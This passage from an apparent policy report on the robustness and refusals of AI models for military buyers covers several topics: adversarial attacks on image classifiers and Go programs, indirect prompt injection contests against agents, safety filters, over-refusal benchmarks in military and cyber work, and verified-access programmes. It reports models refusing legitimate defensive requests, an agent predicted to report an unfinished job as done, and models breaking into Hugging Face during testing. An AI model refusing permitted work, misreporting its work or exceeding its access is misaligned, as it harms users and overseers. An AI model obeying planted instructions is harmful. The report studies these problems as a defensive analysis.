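Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of that average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06, which is small compared with each feature's normal variation, shifts that mean to −0.03y, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, which would have to move by 2.

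The theorem is that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an attacker who can move each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 99 per cent has robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent (0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19).

On unaltered data, the strong feature points the wrong way 5 per cent of the time, while the weak features as a group still point the right way. A classifier that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so the two sorts of feature now conflict 95 per cent of the time, and the strong one is right. These conflicts look the same as the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in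 at most a fifth of them, or 19 per cent of all cases. In the remaining 5 per cent, both sorts of feature point to the wrong label, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 per cent.

A classifier with 96 per cent standard accuracy could have robust accuracy of at most 76 per cent, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95 per cent on both. More data or a bigger network would not raise this limit, since the theorem covers every possible classifier. However, the theorem is about invented data and may not hold for photographs.

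### Replies from real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how much pictures from different categories differ in four standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories, any two training pictures from different categories differ in at least one colour value by 0.21 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. In the other datasets, too, the gap was at least three times the attack's maximum change, after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

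If pictures from different categories are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It can assign each picture to the category that contains the nearest possible example. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own category and at least 2r from every other. After such a change, it is still less than r from its own category and more than r from the rest, so its label stays the same. The data of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because the values of its weak features overlap between categories.

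That classifier would need to know every picture that could belong to each category, which nobody does. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 paper, warns that a robust and accurate classifier may exist without being learnable from data. Yang and colleagues' networks still showed the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy, while their most robust network had 84.7 per cent standard accuracy and 52.3 per cent robust accuracy. The researchers attribute the trade-off to the training methods and have some evidence for this. On photographs of house numbers, dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut one method's loss of standard accuracy from about 3.5 percentage points to 1.5.

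Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the accuracy lost in adversarial training to a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images. They then used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images and trained a robust classifier on the original and additional images together.

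| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with 500,000 extra pictures | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra pictures recovered more than half of the lost standard accuracy and also improved robustness. Even without the extra pictures, some kinds of robustness do not reduce accuracy. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent and standard accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent.

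Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two categories. They proved that the best robust boundary lies close to the ideal one, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to the attack size ε if the ideal boundary is smooth and to √ε if it has corners. Defending against small attacks therefore need not move the boundary far, but the guarantee for finite data requires at least 10¹⁵ examples when ε is 0.1, even if each example is described by only ten numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072.

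### What robust image models cost in 2026

The trade-off persists in models that people have built. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. ImageNet, in the last row, is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Test | Mean standard accuracy of robust models (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Mean loss of standard accuracy (points) |
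| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, usual attack | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

For about half the models, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model of exactly the same design. Without those models, the mean losses are between 4 and 14 points. Hardly any robust model matched its ordinary counterpart, and the two best exceptions were ahead by only 0.4 points. The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so it may miss recent progress. The mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024.

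Larger models and more training data can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a vision model with about 1 billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It reached 83.9 per cent standard and 71 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.8 and 62.1 for the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison. The best ordinary model reaches 91 per cent standard accuracy, so some loss probably remains even at that scale.

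Spending more on training improves robustness only up to a point. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 300 million artificial pictures and got 74 per cent accuracy on pictures altered to fool it, then a record. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Human accuracy on these altered pictures is only about 90 per cent, because some of the changes make a horse, for example, no longer look like a horse.

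Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the share of inputs that an enemy has altered. Yang and colleagues reason that adversaries are "few and far between" for most systems, so a designer who had to choose would probably give up robustness. A self-driving car, for instance, mostly meets ordinary road signs. In Raghunathan and colleagues' figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on unaltered pictures and raises it by 45 on altered ones. If q is the share of altered pictures, the training raises overall accuracy when 45q is greater than 7.9(1 − q), which happens when q is above 15 per cent. With the extra pictures, the threshold falls to just under 6 per cent.

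A force scanning satellite pictures of empty countryside may be far below both figures, while one looking for vehicles that an enemy wants to hide may be far above them. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, but an enemy would alter the pictures that matter most, which is a reason to choose robustness at a lower q. Caution is needed, though, because an enemy in the field has nets, paint and decoys and can seldom adjust individual pixels. Yang and colleagues say that small pixel changes are only a small part of the possible attacks.

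### Superhuman Go programs

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how well 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, handled noise, masking, corrupted pictures and changes of style. Models trained on more data held up better, but the quality of the data, the design of the model and the training objective all mattered more than the amount. These alterations were not aimed at a particular model's weaknesses, whereas an enemy's would be.

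The board game Go offers a purer test, because Go programs are far better than any human and train entirely by playing against an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversaries were not good at Go, and amateurs could beat them, but they lured KataGo into blunders that a human would avoid. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search further ahead reduced its losses, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo made 10 million search steps per move.

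Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the known attack to its training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, it won 92 per cent of games. A later version of KataGo, which had more training on such positions, still lost 56 per cent of games to a new adversary while making 65,536 search steps a move.

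In the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, beat it in 81 per cent of games when KataGo made 512 search steps a move, but in only 4 per cent when it made 4,096. Another adversary, with more training, won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 steps. The third defence was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it.

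KataGo failed because the positions that the adversaries found had never come up in its games against itself. A conflict between accuracy and robustness can't explain these failures. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such conflict, because a move that beats the strongest opponent is simply a good move. Training against any one attack took little computing, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them, and each new adversary found another variation.

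During their training, the adversaries could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, an advantage that a real enemy might lack. But an enemy who captures a drone or buys the same commercial model may have the same access.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Size alone does little to make language models robust either. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI cite earlier research in which larger models without special training were modestly more robust, but not reliably so. In their own study, they let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computing power to reason for longer before answering, and measured how often attacks succeeded.

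In one test the model had to solve a mathematics problem while a message in the prompt tried to make it answer 42. In another it looked up facts on a web page where someone had planted instructions to print a particular word. On tasks like these, which have a clear right answer, attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had not been trained against these attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so here robustness and capability rise together, though both gains require more computing and time.

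The result was weaker for requests to help with wrongdoing. Attackers often found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. An instruction to disregard a source, buried in an intelligence report, is closer to the cases where the rules are clear, provided that the model can tell the report from its orders. In the mathematics test, the researchers had told the model exactly which text to ignore, whereas a targeting cell's system would have to work that out for itself.

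Later studies narrowed the finding. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, showed that smaller public models also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it consistently makes them less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, another 2025 study, found that extra reasoning helps only a model that is already fairly robust. One model that handles both pictures and text gained little from it until the researchers made the part that processes pictures more robust, because reasoning can't do much with a picture the model has already misread.

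### Competitions to hijack agents

An agent, a model that uses tools and takes actions, can be attacked in more ways than a model that only produces text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attempts to make an agent take a forbidden action worked 4.2 per cent of the time when the attacker addressed it directly and 36.8 per cent when the instruction was hidden in material that the agent read. With ten tries per task, a set of attacks that the organisers assembled from the competition succeeded on nearly every task against most models.

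*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, limited to attacks that hid instructions in emails, code, web pages and similar material. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

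Capability explained little of that seventeenfold difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models and also the easiest to hijack. The organisers turned reasoning off in most of the models to be fair to those without it, so the contest didn't measure how much extra reasoning would have helped. The models all date from 2025 and have newer successors.

An attacker can try more than once, so even a success rate as low as 0.5 per cent can lead to a successful attack. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the success rate.

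| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are harder than others and attackers learn as they go. Still, successes kept pace with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Real attackers would usually have a harder time than the participants, who could read the whole conversation leading up to their planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. On the other hand, an agent that took the harmful action and then mentioned it to the user was usually counted as having resisted, even though telling the user would help little if the action were irreversible.

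### What filters cost

A developer can also put filters around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers against written rules about what is allowed. They were built to stop jailbreaks and mainly guard against misuse, so they protect more against a thief using a stolen login than against an instruction planted in a report the model reads.

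In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested its safety filters on 5,000 conversations sampled from its public chatbot. The filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though some of those refusals may have been correct. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, so hardware that could serve 1,000 requests without them could serve about 808 with them.

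The next version reduced that extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, compares four designs, including a reconstruction of the earlier one. The design that Anthropic chose for its products has two stages. A very simple classifier checks everything by reading the model's internal activity, and a stronger combination of classifiers examines only what the first stage flags. This design was the most robust of the four by Anthropic's measure, the number of serious weaknesses human attackers found per thousand queries. It also needed the least computation, and Anthropic judged its refusal rate acceptable.

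Since the system that needed less computation was also more robust, the 23.7 per cent overhead was largely due to an early design. The refusal figures are harder to apply to a military buyer. Members of the public rarely ask about nerve agents, so a filter that blocks every such question would barely raise the refusal rate in a sample of their conversations, but it could make the model useless to a unit that trains soldiers to survive a chemical attack.

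### What a force gets with a better model and what it must buy

A force that buys a more capable model also gets some robustness. The model will probably cope better with noise and unfamiliar styles, and if it can reason at length, it will be better at ignoring planted instructions that clearly conflict with its task. For staff work such as summarising reports, the force would often want the longer reasoning anyway to get better answers. Longer reasoning is less useful to an air-defence crew that cannot wait for it.

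Training an image classifier to resist an enemy who has studied it typically lowers standard accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points and increases training costs several-fold, though more data and larger models can reduce the accuracy loss. For systems that face an opponent who adapts, as in Go, someone has to keep looking for new attacks before the enemy finds them. No developer has yet sold an agent that is immune to planted instructions.

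Some protections work outside the model and do not reduce its accuracy. If each attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, limiting an attacker to five attempts keeps the chance of a break-in to about 2.5 per cent. Keeping copies of the model out of enemy hands makes it harder to train an adversarial system against it, and hiding its reasoning preserves the benefit of longer reasoning. These measures work best for a system on a closed network that reads material from known sources. They work less well for an agent that collects intelligence from the open internet, because an enemy can make another attempt with each page it plants.

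## Tests of refusals in military and cyber work

Soldiers routinely ask about explosives, ambushes and terrorist tactics, and people who defend computer networks ask how intruders break in. Researchers have measured how often models refuse such requests.

### Questions written by Army veterans

In March 2026, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military users, published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers really ask, that come up fairly often, and that current models would probably refuse.

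To score the replies, a program first searched each one for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". A second model, the judge, then classified the replies containing such phrases as refusals on grounds of safety or policy, deflections (generic replies or changes of subject), or statements that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters around the model. They had first tried using the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its safety training.

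Three judges agreed at least 98.6 per cent of the time. The method can still miss vague replies that contain none of the listed phrases, so the true share of useful answers may be lower than reported. It also doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

The table shows results for some of the models. The last column comes from a second set of 1,500 questions, which AI models wrote as variations on the veterans' questions.

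| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Refused (%) | Blank (%) | Answered, AI-written variations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 | 86.7 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 2.1 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 58.1 | 0.3 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 12.8 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 60.3 | 0.5 | 68.7 |
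| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 0.2 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered two-thirds of the American veterans' questions, the highest share of any public model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 per cent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent. Ability doesn't explain these differences. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, answered 38.3 per cent, about nine times as many as GPT-5.2. Reasoning has no consistent effect either. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with reasoning as without it, but DeepSeek R1, which also reasons at length, refused least.

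Military training doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to answer. EdgeRunner made its 20B model by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on military material. The original refused 97.0 per cent of the questions and the military version refused 96.7 per cent. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning sometimes reduced a model's refusals by accident, but here it barely affected them. EdgeRunner Medium refused only 33.8 per cent, but it was built from a different model, Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers didn't test Mistral Small 3.2 itself, so EdgeRunner Medium's lower rate may have little to do with its military training.

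Removing refusals from EdgeRunner 20B raised its answer rate by 66.5 points and lowered its scores on other military tests by about 2 per cent on average.

#### How far the figures apply

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary military use. If one in 20 of a staff's requests were of this kind and the model answered all the others, GPT-5.2 would refuse just under 5 per cent of all requests and DeepSeek R1 about 1.3 per cent. The proportion refused would be much higher for a bomb-disposal unit and close to zero for a payroll office.

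Refusal rates also depend on how requests are worded. Every model in the table answered more of the AI-written variations than of the originals, and GPT-5.2 answered almost four times as many. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, so the study is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would refuse in practice.

Some of the lost answers would be easy to recover. Claude 4.5 Sonnet left 12.8 per cent of the questions blank, and FitzGerald and colleagues presume that a military version could run without the filters that caused these blanks. If Claude then answered all the questions it had left blank, its answer rate would rise from 46.6 to 59.4 per cent.

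EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits if buyers believe that civilian models refuse too much. The only questions it has released are from a third set, which a model wrote and the researchers call unrealistic. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the veterans' questions are as ordinary as the study says. However, the study also reports unflattering figures for EdgeRunner's own 20B model, which is a reason to trust the study more.

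FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse a legitimate military question, and say this requires training them without examples of such refusals. They would keep safeguards that don't interfere with missions, such as those against harassment, and rely on strong security to prevent anyone outside the military from using the models. That security would help against theft, but not against misuse by someone with a valid login, such as the disgruntled service member Eoyang imagines.

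### Knowledge of the rules of war

Questions about military rules draw far fewer refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement (when and how troops may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulations. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. No model refused more than 9 questions, or 1.7 per cent, and most refused none.

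GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions and none of those in ARMOR. Johns and colleagues had checked the ARMOR questions to keep out violence, so that particular words would not set off safety filters. The ARMOR questions are also about what a rule permits, whereas the veterans' questions were chosen to provoke refusals. ARMOR is therefore weak evidence of how often models would refuse a soldier, but it does test whether the answers are right, which the EdgeRunner study did not.

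In one question, a unit has found a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage but would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. One wrong answer forbids any attack that would kill a civilian, and a model that chose it could lead the force to forgo a lawful attack. The other wrong answer permits this attack without restriction, which could contribute to a war crime.

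Knowing these rules is therefore both a safety property and a military skill, because it helps prevent unlawful killing and lets commanders know how much they are free to do. Another question concerns self-defence. Under the rules, troops may respond with more intense force than the attacker used, provided that the nature, duration and scope of the response don't exceed what is required. An adviser that always recommended the least possible force would be wrong about the rules and could get soldiers killed, even though its advice might sound safe.

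ARMOR is one of the few tests whose score measures both safety and usefulness, at least for an army that means to obey the law. But it measures knowledge rather than conduct. A model might recognise the rule on proportionality in a quiz and still ignore it when drawing up a list of targets, particularly if its training had rewarded long lists. By Christiano's definition, ARMOR tests part of a model's competence but not its alignment.

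The test is also fairly easy. Many wrong answers are as extreme as the two above, and some questions have little to do with fighting, such as how an ethics official should respond to a query about a general's financial disclosure. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. Even the best models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning, where they had to weigh one duty against another. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, and they were not asked to reason before answering, so current models that reason first may well do better.

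The few refusals tended to be about important subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control status, which governs when a crew may fire, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused some about neutral countries. Johns and colleagues say that models with high scores on civilian safety tests can be less useful in operations. That may be true, but they report no civilian safety scores to compare. They also count any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be formatting errors.

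### Cyber defenders who get refused

In cyber work, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. To remove a malicious program, a defender has to learn how it restarts after a reboot, which its author also had to know. The two may ask a model the same question in the same words.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting replies too vague to act on as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent.

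The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing gaps that an intruder could use) and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests to analyse logs (records of what a system has done), which rarely mention methods of attack.

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues present this as a main cause of the problem, but their percentages imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have been of requests without one. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program given only whether a request contained such words or a claim of authorisation did little better than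 chance, while one given a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning did well. Avoiding a few words would therefore not have helped most of the students.

Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make it more likely to refuse. It refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students claimed authorisation, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of requests without such a claim. Part of that gap could arise because people explain themselves more when they ask for something sensitive. To test this, the researchers removed the claims from those requests and tried them again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so most of the gap came from the claims themselves.

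Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones. That would be sensible if attackers made such claims more often than defenders do, and only about 6 per cent of the students' requests contained one. A model that receives only text cannot check the claim. This is a bigger problem for an automated defender, whose standing instructions would probably include such a claim. A student can reword a refused request, but an agent might leave the system exposed and report the job as done. This is a prediction, because Campbell and colleagues didn't test agents.

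The three models date from 2024, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

One remedy is to judge requests by what an answer would contribute, whatever the user's stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would help an attack, and how dangerous that attack would be, against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Technical complexity affects both the risk and the benefit. This approach should help with requests that are clearly more useful to attackers or to defenders. It can't settle whether to answer a request to scan a private program for security flaws, which could come from the program's owner or from someone who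 has stolen it.

### Taking the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to stop a model from learning dangerous skills. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing and the developer can't recall them.

The Chinese company Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October. British and American government tests of its predecessor, K3, had shown why refusals alone might not be enough. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

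Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training and measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, but it doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which would matter to someone who needed a particular exploit to work.

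Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced its model's unintended hacking skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. Reading a large program and working out why it crashes takes much of the skill needed to exploit it, so a good coding model will probably remain fairly good at hacking.

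The loss in general ability appears to be small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. But Moonshot did not report a score for the version trained with the material, so the effect on ordinary coding is unknown. The loss of some hacking skill also affects defenders, who use exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

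#### Dangerous biology

Filtering has worked much better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material about dangerous biology. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another, a small language model reviewed some of them so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

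The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that could help someone develop a weapon, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The gap in the models' knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many steps as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

Several differences could explain why the biology filter removed much more of the capability it targeted. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, which appear in documents that a filter can recognise, while hacking draws on general programming skill. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the text from the start of training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which was already pretrained, so it could filter only the later stages. K3.1 Pro is also more than 400 times larger than the biology models, and nobody has shown publicly that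 the biology result holds at that size.

The finding that general ability survived covers only skills unrelated to the filtered material. A military medical unit preparing for biological attacks would need some of the knowledge that the filter removes. It might be able to supply that knowledge in the prompt, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information provided there. The researchers regard this as a weakness, since an attacker could do the same with a search tool. It could be an advantage for a military force, which could keep sensitive manuals in a restricted library and let the model read them only when an authorised person is asking.

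### Checking the user

Refusal training and data filtering apply to everyone who uses the same version of a model. Verified-access programmes instead try to separate users by checking who they are and what work they do, then giving them a version with fewer safeguards. This check provides evidence of authorisation that was missing in the student competition, where the model had only a claim in the prompt.

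OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme with two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack.

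| Version | Requests completed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself still refused them. Buyers therefore may not be able to solve the refusal problem by switching off filters. Daybreak Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, so the 2 per cent probably understates how much it helps most of its users.

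GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. A force might therefore want both models and reserve GPT-5.6-Cyber for work that Sol refuses.

Some evidence of results comes from outside tests. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them, and Google has issued a fix. An executive at the security company SpecterOps says the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publicise these successes, but it gives no figures for how many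 impostors have passed its checks or whether its customers now suffer fewer break-ins.

The programme is growing nonetheless. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. Later that month, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, so its experience could eventually provide a much better test than a company's own examples.

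#### What verification costs

Users can avoid some refusals by completing paperwork and waiting to be verified. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous work.

| Level | Main purpose | Who can apply | Default user limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
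| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

A government team applying for Red Team Access must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. Decisions at this level currently take more than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Members can still encounter refusals and filters during approved work, and Anthropic says it is trying to reduce these interruptions.

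These delays matter less if a unit applies before it needs the model, but a team that first discovers during an intrusion that its model won't analyse the malicious program can't wait even two days. Members must also normally let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A unit doing secret work would need an exemption or a separate system.

The programme also excludes some of what a military cyber force does. At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that make a service unavailable, and physical damage. For example, a team could get permission to test its own country's power grid, but not to shut down an enemy's.

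#### Government versions

Government versions apply the same idea to a whole class of customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models that only people working in classified environments can use. According to Anthropic, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, and went through the same safety testing as its other models.

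The announcement gives no refusal rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An agency with access could easily measure it by putting EdgeRunner's 221 questions to Claude Gov and to the ordinary model released at the same time. It should also check the answers for accuracy and add some requests that a military model ought to refuse, such as one for a plan to smuggle out classified files, because otherwise a model that did whatever anyone asked would get the best score.

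Verifying users, even perfectly, does not remove the risks that come from the model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and recommends keeping them in isolated environments and reviewing risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's own testers, who would have passed any identity check, were running its models when the models broke into Hugging Face in July.

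## Comparisons of safety and capability across models

Comparisons across many models suggest that some kinds of safety improve with capability, others have been largely unrelated to it, and a few have got worse as models became more capable. Buying the newest model may therefore solve only part of a military force's safety problem.

### How to compare many models at once

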